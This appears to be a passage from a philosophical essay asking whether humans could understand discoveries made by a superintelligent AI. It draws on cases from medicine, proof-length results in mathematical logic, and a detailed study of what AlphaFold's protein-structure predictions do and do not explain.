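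The medical cases are closer to the drug in the earlier example. Surgeons began to use ether in 1846. For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory was that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because the drugs that dissolved best in fat were the most potent. From the 1980s, pharmacologists found that the drugs act on proteins instead. For example, mice with a small change in one receptor protein are much less sensitive to the anaesthetic propofol. Researchers still only partly understand how these effects cause a loss of consciousness.

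Patients were far better off with ether than they would have been waiting for an explanation, but the lack of one harmed some of them. In 1960, doctors in Melbourne described a young man with a broken leg who feared the anaesthetic more than the injury, because ten of his relatives had died after being anaesthetised. The family had what doctors now call malignant hyperthermia, an inherited condition in which some anaesthetics make the muscles release calcium uncontrollably and the body overheat. A century of mostly safe operations had not revealed the family's risk, but once researchers had traced this process, doctors could test the relatives of such patients and choose other drugs.

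Lithium is a strong historical case for the view. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it in 1949, while looking for a toxin that he believed caused mania. The guinea pigs he injected became placid, so he gave lithium to ten manic patients, and they improved. More than 75 years later, researchers have proposed several mechanisms but agree on none. Lithium still prevents relapses and lowers the risk of suicide. Few people would conclude that Cade should have waited for an explanation, even though psychiatrists cannot reliably predict whom lithium will help and have to monitor patients' blood because the useful dose is close to a poisonous one.

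*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) goes further back, to Mayan astronomers who predicted celestial events without any idea of gravity. It also gives examples that weaken the historical argument. Ptolemy believed he was working from principles about cosmic harmony, and Kepler believed he was finding the physical causes of planetary motion. James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electromagnetism with the help of imaginary whirling vortices, which physicists later dropped while keeping the equations. Cade's toxin is a similar case. These scientists all had explanations, often wrong ones, which they used to decide what to try next.

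### Knowledge that rests on trust

A different defence starts from people's dependence on testimony. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it, if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. Hardwig believed in relativity although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the papers that supported it. If he had insisted on thinking for himself about everything, his beliefs would have been cruder and less reliable.

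Scientists depend on one another in the same way, as they did in the search for the Higgs boson. Hardwig's own example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig thought that either someone can know a thing without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community of physicists knows it.

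If physicists can know things this way, a defender of results can ask why people could not also know what a superintelligence has found. But Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The 99 physicists had it between them. With a superintelligence, the chain might end at the machine, and Hardwig did not consider whether a machine could count as someone who has the evidence.

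Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks present AI systems cannot play this part. The reason is much the same as Heidari and Mohseni's, that trust needs someone others can hold to account. An instrument cannot take responsibility, but scientists can rely on it because some person understands it and answers for it. Nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to do that. *Of Opaque Oracles* disputes this, and presents AlphaFold2 as an opaque system that scientists can rely on without such trust.

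The reply is persuasive where people can test a system often, since nobody needs a person to blame to believe a thermometer that has always been right. It is weaker for the waste store, because when engineers cannot test a claim, they normally rely on the honesty and competence of the people who made it, and Koskinen says that kind of trust is missing.

### What a track record leaves out

The main objection to relying on results is that a system's track record covers only conditions like those in which people have already tested it. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives two reasons why high scores on past data cannot by themselves justify relying on a neural network. First, extreme events are more common in many domains than standard statistics suggest, so even a large test may miss the ones that matter. Second, networks that score equally well in testing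 can behave very differently in use, and their opacity makes it hard to tell which will fail.

Outside science, a system that worked well in one country has done poorly in others. IBM's Watson for Oncology gave accurate diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients in the United States, according to Durán. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the best judgement of local doctors.

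The failure of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a clearer illustration. Durán (2025) uses it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* to discuss Humphreys's objection that a single grave error can destroy a system's claim to be reliable, however rare such errors are. Ariane 5's guidance software included modules that had worked on Ariane 4. One of them converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold only smaller numbers. Ariane 5 flew differently and exceeded the limit, and about 37 seconds after launch it veered off course and destroyed itself. The module's record on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it would work on this flight, but an engineer who had known why the conversion was safe on Ariane 4 could have seen that it might not be safe on a faster rocket.

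Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a serious problem, and part of his solution is to make reliability conditional. A face-recognition system may be reliable for uncovered faces, but when people start wearing masks, its users should suspend their belief in it until someone adapts it. Other errors occur because nobody thought to include a relevant factor. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. To deal with such errors, Durán relies on scientists and doctors to debate and cross-check the results, which he admits partly returns the job to human judgement.

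People can suspend belief when conditions change only if they notice the change and realise that it matters. A mask is easy to notice, but the engineers who knew that Ariane 5 would fly differently did not realise how this would affect one line of code. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman asks over what range of cases people should measure an algorithm's reliability. It is hard to choose a sensible range without some idea of which differences could affect the outcome.

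Careful observation can also provide warning of a failure, even when no one can explain it. In 1961, doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects by noticing a pattern among newborns, almost half a century before biochemists identified the drug's main target in the body. But observation catches such a failure only after people have been harmed, and by then thalidomide had injured about 10,000 babies.

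A better answer from those who think reliable results are enough is to ask the superintelligence when its findings will stop holding. It would probably be better than any engineer at foreseeing another failure like Ariane's. But people would then depend on the track record of its warnings, which would be shortest for rare and unfamiliar conditions, where they would most need the warnings to be right.

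### Whether insisting on understanding would slow science

Shalyt and fellow physicists raise what they call a provocative possibility, that some AI discoveries will rest on new mathematics that AI systems can communicate to one another but cannot explain to people. In that case, they write, attempts at human understanding "might just slow down progress".

They do not endorse the idea, and most of their paper argues for AI systems that help to find principles and ask the right questions. They point out that people might not recognize an important discovery if it took a form that no human could interpret. They also think physics would still need explicit theories that experiments could prove wrong. They draw on the philosopher Mario Bunge, who complained that a theory linking only inputs to outputs gives critics nothing specific to challenge. When such a system fails, engineers can retrain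 it, but they have no mistaken assumption to find and replace. Major changes in physics have also often begun where data were scarce or misunderstood, which is where systems that learn from large amounts of data have the least to work with.

The worry about delay applies most strongly to a rule that nobody may use a result until someone understands it. Under that rule, patients would still be waiting for lithium. Psychiatrists prescribed it while researchers looked for the mechanism, so the search did not delay treatment. Similarly, people could study a superintelligence's older results while it went on to new ones. People would fall further behind each year, but the research would slow down only if the superintelligence had to wait for them.

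## The view that people could follow whatever AI discovers, and the limits it meets

People might not fall behind if the superintelligence were also a good teacher. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) think this is achievable. Mario Krenn is a physicist whose programs design quantum experiments. He and his colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new, and they distinguish three roles a machine can play.

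AI can act as what has been called a computational microscope, showing scientists things that no experiment can yet show. For example, simulations of the coronavirus spike protein revealed previously unknown functions of the sugars attached to it. These functions differ between the protein's open and closed shapes. Biologists could then use this idea without running the full simulation again.

Computer results can also inspire scientists. Chemists who used a computer to search for crystal forms of ammonia at high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, rather than the densely packed NH₃ molecules they might have expected. They realised that half the molecules had passed a hydrogen nucleus to the other half, as acids do to bases, and they now apply this principle to matter at high pressure without any simulation.

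In both cases the machine found something and people worked out what it meant. Krenn and colleagues most want to see an "agent of understanding", a machine that understands a discovery itself and can teach it. They had found no example by 2022. They propose a test for one, in which the machine explains a theory to a human student and a human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the machine has understood the theory. They believe that such teaching should always be possible, even when the machine's understanding goes far beyond any human expert's.

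Krenn and colleagues give little argument for "always". A successful lesson is good evidence that the teacher understands, but they also assume the converse, that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it. A physicist who can't teach quantum theory to a four-year-old still understands quantum theory. If a superintelligence couldn't explain a discovery to people, the reason might likewise be their limits rather than its lack of understanding.

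Explaining is also a separate skill from discovering. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) points out that an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another, so the machine would have to understand both the mathematics and how people understand it. A superintelligence would probably have this skill too, and experiments in which today's AI teaches people give some early evidence for this.

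Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to uncover a great deal of interesting mathematics soon. They want mathematicians to use AI to interpret and combine its findings and to develop new ways of presenting them. They think people should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and instead work on being able to understand them.

### Whether people can explain anything that has an explanation

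David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, has an argument for "always". In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that any mind can understand. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer, of the kind Alan Turing described in 1936, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
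2. The laws of physics allow such a computer to simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes, and thinking is a physical process.
3. A person can do what a universal computer does, because she can follow the instructions of any program with pencil and paper.
4. A superintelligence could therefore be faster than people and have more memory, but it could not do a kind of thinking that is closed to them in principle.
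5. People can make up the difference in speed and memory with computers.

Deutsch adds that believing other minds could explain something that people never could, whatever help they had, means believing that the world is not really explicable. He thinks that amounts to believing in the supernatural.

A person can carry out a computation without grasping what it is about. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would be in a similar position, and would not get far. If she did one step of arithmetic every second for fifty years, without sleeping, she would complete about 1.6 billion steps, which a single modern AI chip does in a few millionths of a second. Even with unlimited time, she might understand no more than Beisbart's Susan.

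Extra memory would not obviously let people follow what AI discovers either. A person who consults an explanation stored on a computer one page at a time may never have the whole of it in mind. If surgeons could enlarge her brain to hold all of it, she might well understand it, but the argument would then be about people like Chiang's metahumans.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that his argument doesn't depend on people literally computing with pencil and paper. People understand new things by inventing ideas, and no one has found a limit to the ideas they can invent. That may be true, but it is then a conjecture about human creativity, supported by a few centuries of science but not much by Turing's result about computers.

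### Minds with built-in limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. A rat can learn many mazes, but no amount of practice will teach it one that requires turning at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky thinks that humans have a "science-forming faculty" with limits of its own. He regards such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

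The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. McGinn's main example is consciousness. He argues that people understand a thing by breaking it into parts and finding the laws that relate them, and that they cannot explain conscious states in terms of parts of the brain this way. On his view, there is a natural explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and a different sort of mind might find it easy, but humans will never understand it.

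Others have reached similar conclusions. Steven Pinker points out that evolution tends to produce no more ability than reproduction requires, and that human ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children. Scientific American's *Is science infinite* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who compares people to a monkey that cannot comprehend Darwinism and suspects that very complex systems such as brains will be the first things they fail to understand. Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has some structure and that there must be thoughts it cannot think. A superintelligence would also be finite, so by Fodor's reasoning it would have blind spots too, and the only worry for people is that these would differ from their own.

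Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that these writers confuse two kinds of failure. People might be unable to form an accurate theory of some part of nature, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out how many edges and faces there are in a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but they cannot picture one as they can picture a cube. McGinn concludes that people cannot form an accurate theory of consciousness, but the evidence he gives, that his head spins when he thinks about it, points to the milder failure to grasp it intuitively.

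They also object that McGinn and Chomsky consider only a single, unaided brain. Alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago could have argued that human brains would never understand curved space-time because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people now understand curved space-time with the help of writing, mathematics, instruments and one another.

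Metaphors also help, and people can build one on another. Newton explained planetary orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while an expert often knows roughly what to expect before calculating. The expert understands the theory by de Regt's test, even though its central objects look like nothing in everyday life.

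Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if human understanding has a limit, people will find each step towards it harder than the last, rather than come to a sudden stop. They put the burden of proof on McGinn to show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented, could help people understand consciousness at all. This seems right as a reply to McGinn, because it is hard to be confident that a question is unanswerable when people have only recently begun to study it.

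Boudry and colleagues' argument is less reassuring about superintelligence, because the aids to understanding they count include climate models, in which computers do most of the work. If a person understands the climate whenever she has a computer that models it, then anyone with access to a superintelligence understands everything it has found, and the dispute is settled by definition. If she has to grasp the matter herself, then tools help only to the extent that they improve her own understanding. Boudry and colleagues recognize this difficulty. They say that Chomsky overlooked the possibility that science could advance beyond human comprehension, and they allow that one day nobody may be able to grasp some theories.

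### How a new concept can shorten a proof

An explanation could also be too long for people to follow, even if they could understand each step. Mathematicians can be exact about this, because a formal proof has a measurable length.

That length depends on which concepts the proof may use. First-order logic allows general statements about objects, such as "every number has a successor". Second-order logic also allows general statements about sets of objects, such as "every set of numbers that has a member has a smallest member". In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced what logicians now call his speed-up theorem, which concerns theorems that both a lower-order and a higher-order system can prove. For any rule that computes one number from another, however fast its results grow, some of these theorems have a proof of *k* lines in the higher-order system but need more lines in the lower-order system than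 the rule gives for *k*.

A statement can have a short proof in one formal system but only extremely long proofs in a weaker one. An example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in first-order arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and first-order arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. First-order arithmetic proves only truths, so there is no such proof, and the sentence is true. This argument is short, but it relies on the fact that first-order arithmetic proves only truths, which second-order arithmetic can establish but first-order arithmetic itself cannot. First-order arithmetic can still prove the sentence by checking every possible proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and showing that none of them proves it.

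The philosopher George Boolos found a more natural example and published it in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, goes through it in detail. It concerns a function *f* of two positive whole numbers, with three rules:

- f(1, x) = 2x
- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The values grow extremely fast. When the first number is 2, the function gives powers of two, so f(2, 5) is 32. When the first number is 3, it gives towers of powers, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below. A tower of four 2s, f(3, 4), is 65,536. A tower of five has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

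Now suppose that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. Boolos's conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. Anybody can see that this follows, because the property passes from each number to the next for ever. But the premises don't justify an "and so on for ever" step in a first-order proof. Roughly speaking, the proof has to climb from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time. Boolos showed that the number of symbols in the shortest proof in a standard first-order system is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos, which is more than any creature or device could ever write down.

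The second-order proof takes a page or two. It begins by defining N as the smallest set that contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. The aim is to show that applying *f* to members of N always gives a member of N.

The value of f(1, x) is 2 when x is 1 and goes up by two each time x goes up by one, so it stays in N. If f(n, x) stays in N for some n, then f(n + 1, x) does too, because its first value is 2 and each later value comes from applying f(n, …) to the value before. So f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is also in N, and it has the property D because every member of N does.

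Nobody had to work out f(5, 5). Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, quickly verified a version of the proof that Ketland had broken into fourteen short lemmas. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) also got a computer to find the proof automatically, but only after people had supplied one or two definitions. The difficult part was thinking of something like the set N.

People might be able to follow a proof of a billion lines if a new concept made it short enough to read, and a superintelligence that was better than people at inventing concepts might find one. But no concept can do this for every theorem. Suppose mathematicians had a formula that took the length of any theorem and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every string of symbols up to that maximum. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved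 in 1936 that no program can decide this, so no such formula exists, and some short theorems have shortest proofs of enormous length. The same is true of any richer system people might adopt, as long as a computer can check its proofs.

These results don't show how often the theorems people care about are like this. Even a superintelligence couldn't write out Boolos's first-order proof, because the universe is too small to hold it. The proofs that matter in practice are those short enough for a machine but too long for a person, and some already exist. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't be divided into two groups without one group containing three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Reading it at a page a minute, day and night, would take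 a person more than 100,000 years. Nobody knows whether a short proof exists.

### Whether nature has short descriptions

The same question arises outside mathematics. A scientific theory is often a short description of a long list of facts, as the pendulum formula is for the table of swings. If most things had no short description, many explanations would have to be long, because no shorter one would be true.

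A simple counting argument seems to show that very few strings have short descriptions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, where each bit is a 0 or a 1. Shortening one by more than 10 bits means describing it in 89 bits or fewer, and only 2⁹⁰ − 1 strings are that short. Each of these can describe only one 100-bit string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the 100-bit strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits. The same holds for longer strings and for any description language fixed in advance.

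But the argument counts all possible strings equally, as if the data came from coin tosses, and nature does not seem to work like that. Astronomers can compress centuries of observations of the planets into a few laws and some starting positions. Winsberg's example of the folding protein suggests that other parts of nature compress less well. Counting strings can't show which parts compress well, so scientists have to find out case by case.

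Having a short description is also different from being easy to understand. A list of the positions of all the molecules in a can of gas could not be short, yet a physicist understands why heating the can raises the pressure. Conversely, Boolos's function has a three-line definition, but its values soon become too large to write down.

It is also very hard to show that a short description does not exist. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that each formal system has a length limit, and that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its shortest description exceeds this limit, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings. So if a superintelligence gave people a million-page explanation, they could seldom be sure that no shorter one existed.

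### Too hard, too long or too many

People who doubt that humans could keep up may have any of three barriers in mind, and the remedies for them are quite different.

Some results might be impossible for any human to grasp, even with unlimited time, more colleagues and a perfect teacher. Chomsky calls these mysteries, and a single one would refute the belief that a machine can always teach what it understands. Perhaps only a change to the human brain would make them understandable. Nobody has a confirmed example, and one would be hard to recognise, because a person who still doesn't understand a result after ten years might have understood it with more time.

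Other results might be within people's ability to understand but take longer than a lifetime to learn. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a published conversation between two mathematicians, supposes that AI can solve alone any problem it could solve with human help, and that it explains its results better than any human could. Even then, Kontorovich expects that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics for the first time would usually take three to five years of hard work, as it does now. Koberda is unsure whether AI could speed this up, since much of the learning seems to come from the struggle. At that rate, if a result depended on twenty such pieces, one person would need sixty to a hundred years to learn them all.

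Specialists can sometimes divide a long explanation among themselves or find a concept that shortens it. Finding such a concept is one aim of current work to shorten the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither remedy is certain to be available. I expect this barrier to matter more than the first, because it requires no special assumption about the human brain, only that some important explanations are long and cannot be divided into parts.

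Finally, AI may produce more results than the available people can study, even if a good student could learn any one of them. Etingof and Gerovitch report that AI can already produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. In the three years that a mathematician might spend on one deep piece of mathematics, a single system working at that rate would produce about 26,000 results. Few would be deep, and nobody would want to learn them all. Terence Tao calls this situation "proof abundance", according to Brune and van Erven's *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026). *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches a large release of AI-generated mathematics from OpenAI for new methods and concepts, which is one way to decide what deserves a closer look.

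How far people get with this barrier depends a good deal on what they choose to do. Universities could train more mathematicians and reward them for explaining results, and an AI could advise them on which results to learn first. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) starts from the premise that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all of mathematics, and argues that human understanding can still deepen. In an earlier talk, he described a future in which the way academic institutions work causes that understanding to stall, and he thinks this is plausibly what will happen if the institutions do not adapt.

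If people neglect results they could understand, later results could also become impossible for them to follow. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) asks what will happen when AI builds more and more on its own results that no human has digested. Someone who wanted to understand the newest theorem would then first have to learn the unexplained results it depends on. Even if each was easy enough to learn, a thousand of them could add up to an explanation too long for anyone's lifetime.

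## AlphaFold: accurate prediction and what it left unexplained

Biologists already work with many results that nobody can derive. Since 2021 DeepMind has published more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, and no one can state the rule it uses to get from a sequence of amino acids to a shape. Although AlphaFold does one kind of task and is nothing like a superintelligence, it is a good case for studying what people lose when a machine supplies the answers.

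After AlphaFold 2 won the field's main contest in 2020, the organisers announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem, a claim that Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, call surprising. Researchers use that phrase for three different questions, which *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* takes from the biophysicist Ken Dill and his colleagues:

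- What structure will a given sequence take?
- Which forces make that structure more stable than the alternatives?
- By what path does the chain get there so quickly?

In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can return to its original structure on its own, so its amino acid sequence must contain the information needed to fold it. The usual explanation is that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable one. But even someone who knew every force involved would still have to find that shape among all the possible ones.

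Levinthal (1969) estimated how many shapes a protein could take. A protein of 150 amino acids can vary in about 450 independent ways: 300 rotations along the chain and 150 angles of the side chains. According to Heidenreich's notes on the paper, this gives 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, and a protein could try at most 10⁸ of them in the few seconds it takes to fold. A random search would take about 10²⁹² times as long.

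Proteins do not find their shapes by searching at random. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a small energy penalty for each wrong local arrangement would shorten the search to a realistic time. Before AlphaFold, then, theorists understood in general how folding could be fast, but for most proteins they could not work out the final shape or the route to it.

### From a sequence to a structure

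*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes two older ways of predicting protein structures. Some researchers simulated the physical forces, which took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. Others inferred structures from proteins' evolutionary history. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on this evolutionary information, though its designers also built some geometry into the network.

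The system first searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 95 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the protein may stop working unless position 95 changes too. So the two positions tend to change together over millions of years, and such a pattern in the aligned sequences suggests that they are close in space.

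AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table, called the pair representation, with one row and one column for every amino acid. The entry for amino acids 20 and 95 is a set of numbers representing their relative position. The network updates the alignment and the table in 48 successive blocks, using information from each to update the other. Many of these updates work on triangles of amino acids. If 20 is close to 95, and 95 is close to 140, then 20 and 140 cannot be far apart. The designers built such triangles into the calculation, and the network learned from examples how to use them.

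Next, a part called the structure module turns the table into positions in space. It treats the amino acids as separate pieces, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and turns each one into place. The chain can break along the way, so the module can correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs several more times, each time using its previous output as a starting point.

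AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 usually means the prediction is very accurate, and a score above 70 usually means the backbone, the main line of the chain, is right. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the true accuracy for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76.

The network learned by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions matched known structures, without being given a theory of folding. It places hydrogen bonds well, although its designers included no formula for scoring them. Like Beisbart's Susan, the designers can describe every operation in the calculation but cannot say what rule, if any, the learned numbers represent.

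### How accurate it is

The contest, CASP, takes place every two years. Its organisers use structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released, so entrants cannot look up the answers. In CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold was typically off by less than that. Jumper and colleagues then tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms.

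AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply when the databases held fewer than about 30 related sequences. It also did worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins.

DeepMind's public database began with over 360,000 predicted structures from 21 organisms, according to the review *Deep Learning-Driven Protein Structure Prediction and Design* (2025), and passed 200 million within about a year. Experimenters had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank by 2020, after half a century of work in which a single protein could take years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that another system, ESMFold, has predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins from microbes sampled in the wild, without aligning related sequences for each one.

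AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on evolutionary data than AlphaFold 2 did, and it builds a structure by starting with atoms in random positions and removing the noise in steps. On a standard test it placed 81 per cent of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier system.

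That figure overstates its accuracy. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on 2,600 protein–molecule complexes released after the training data ended. All four did well when the training data contained a similar molecule in a similar pocket and became less accurate as the resemblance decreased. A newer system, Boltz-2, was trained on almost two more years of data but was no better on unfamiliar cases. The systems usually found the right pocket on the protein but had trouble when a molecule sat in it in a way not found in the training data. People designing new drugs often need to predict these unfamiliar arrangements.

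As of 2026, biologists can get a good predicted structure for most single proteins in minutes, but they have to be much more careful with predictions of what binds to those proteins and how.

### Whether the network learned any physics

AlphaFold might have learned something like the forces that hold a protein together, or only which sequences go with which shapes. Several groups have tried to find out which by giving it problems where the two kinds of knowledge would lead to different answers.

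In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) give the best evidence that AlphaFold learned some of the physics of protein folding. They took 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures of varying quality, and gave AlphaFold one candidate at a time with the protein's sequence, but without the related sequences that provide evolutionary information. A score based mainly on AlphaFold's confidence still ranked the candidates very well. Its average correlation with their true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a program with a hand-written energy formula. AlphaFold's predictions were poor when it had neither a candidate nor related sequences.

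They conclude that the network has learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how well a shape suits a sequence. On this reading, it needs evolutionary data mainly to narrow the search for the right shape, which gets it around Levinthal's problem. By "energy" they do not mean the literal thermodynamic quantity. Because the 133 proteins might have been in the network's training data, they repeated the test on proteins from CASP14, where AlphaFold beat every method entered for that task.

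The structures AlphaFold 2 produces on its way to an answer reveal little about how a protein folds. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) collected 170 proteins whose folding experimenters had studied. Ninety fold in a single step, and the other eighty pass through an intermediate shape. They tested whether the series of structures from each of eight prediction programs showed which kind a protein was. AlphaFold 2 was right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 66 per cent for a rule based only on the chain's length. Its intermediate shapes also matched experiments very badly for seven out of nine proteins.

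This is a strange test because nobody designed those series to represent folding. Real proteins don't start with all their pieces at one point and then separate. The failure therefore doesn't show that AlphaFold has learned nothing about forces. But it does show that a program can predict the final structure correctly with almost no information about the path, so an answer to Dill's first question need not contain an answer to his third.

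Some proteins have two stable folds. In the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, one end changes from helices to sheets when the protein binds to its partners. A system that had learned how a protein's energy depends on its shape should find both folds. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins. The predictions included both folds for only 32 of the proteins, although both were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. AlphaFold found the second fold for only one of seven proteins outside the training data. The fold that AlphaFold 2 predicted more accurately and confidently was the lower-energy one only half the time.

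Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree that this is all memorization. They divided related sequences into small clusters and found that AlphaFold 2 could predict the second shape from some of them. It succeeded less often when they scrambled the evolutionary signal in those clusters. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) replied by running twelve of the clusters through CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers had retrained without any second shapes. None of CFold's 1,200 predictions matched experiment.

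The reply is strong for proteins that switch folds, which may be 4 or 5 per cent of all proteins, but it should not be extended to everything AlphaFold does. In a broader test, CFold correctly predicted 57 per cent of alternative shapes it had never seen, mostly where the change was small or moderate. Both critical papers also share an author, Porter. The papers' results are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's if the learned function is good at telling a nearly right structure from a bad one but poor at choosing between two quite different structures that are both right.

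*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports the test that is easiest to interpret, because it examines a simple hypothetical change to a protein. CDK2 is an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position. The researchers then changed the eleven amino acids that hold it there. In one version they substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that had held the ATP. In another they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which is bulky, and in a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

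A chemist would expect ATP to stop binding in at least the last two cases. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems mostly still placed it in or near the same position, sometimes with atoms overlapping. When the researchers made the same changes to 285 other complexes, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in its original position in more than half of the complexes it had first predicted correctly.

They also ran detailed physical simulations of CDK2 to check what should have happened. ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the normal enzyme, 42 per cent with glycine, and never in the other two versions. The glycine test is therefore weaker evidence than the other two, since ATP might have stayed bound. The network probably still predicted binding because a search for related sequences returns nearly the same list after eleven changes as before, so its input barely changes.

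AlphaFold 3 was somewhat sensitive to chemistry. As the researchers blocked more of the points where a glucose molecule forms hydrogen bonds, it gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, though later than the simulations suggested it should. But like the table of pendulum swings, the system is least dependable for conditions unlike those in its data, so a biologist still needs chemistry to predict what a drastic change to a binding site would do.

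### What biologists have done with the structures

Much of AlphaFold's use is in experimental work. Crystallographers often need a rough model to start from when they work out a structure from X-ray data, and AlphaFold supplies one. Its predictions also help microscopists fit atoms into blurred images of large molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes earlier drug-discovery trials in which chemists searched for new binding molecules with either AlphaFold 2 models or experimental structures. Both kinds of structure led to similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality.

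AlphaFold seems to have increased experimental work. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Laboratories that take up new tools may have been more productive anyway, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the finding counts against the fear that predictions would make researchers stop determining structures by experiment.

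Predicted structures have also helped people understand things they did not understand before. Biologists knew of several proteins that sperm need for fertilisation, but not how these proteins worked together. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and their collaborators used AlphaFold to look for proteins that bind to them, and it predicted that two of the known proteins join with a third, Tmem81. The biologists removed Tmem81 from zebrafish and mice, and the males were infertile or nearly so. In zebrafish, they found that the three proteins together form the site where a protein on the egg attaches.

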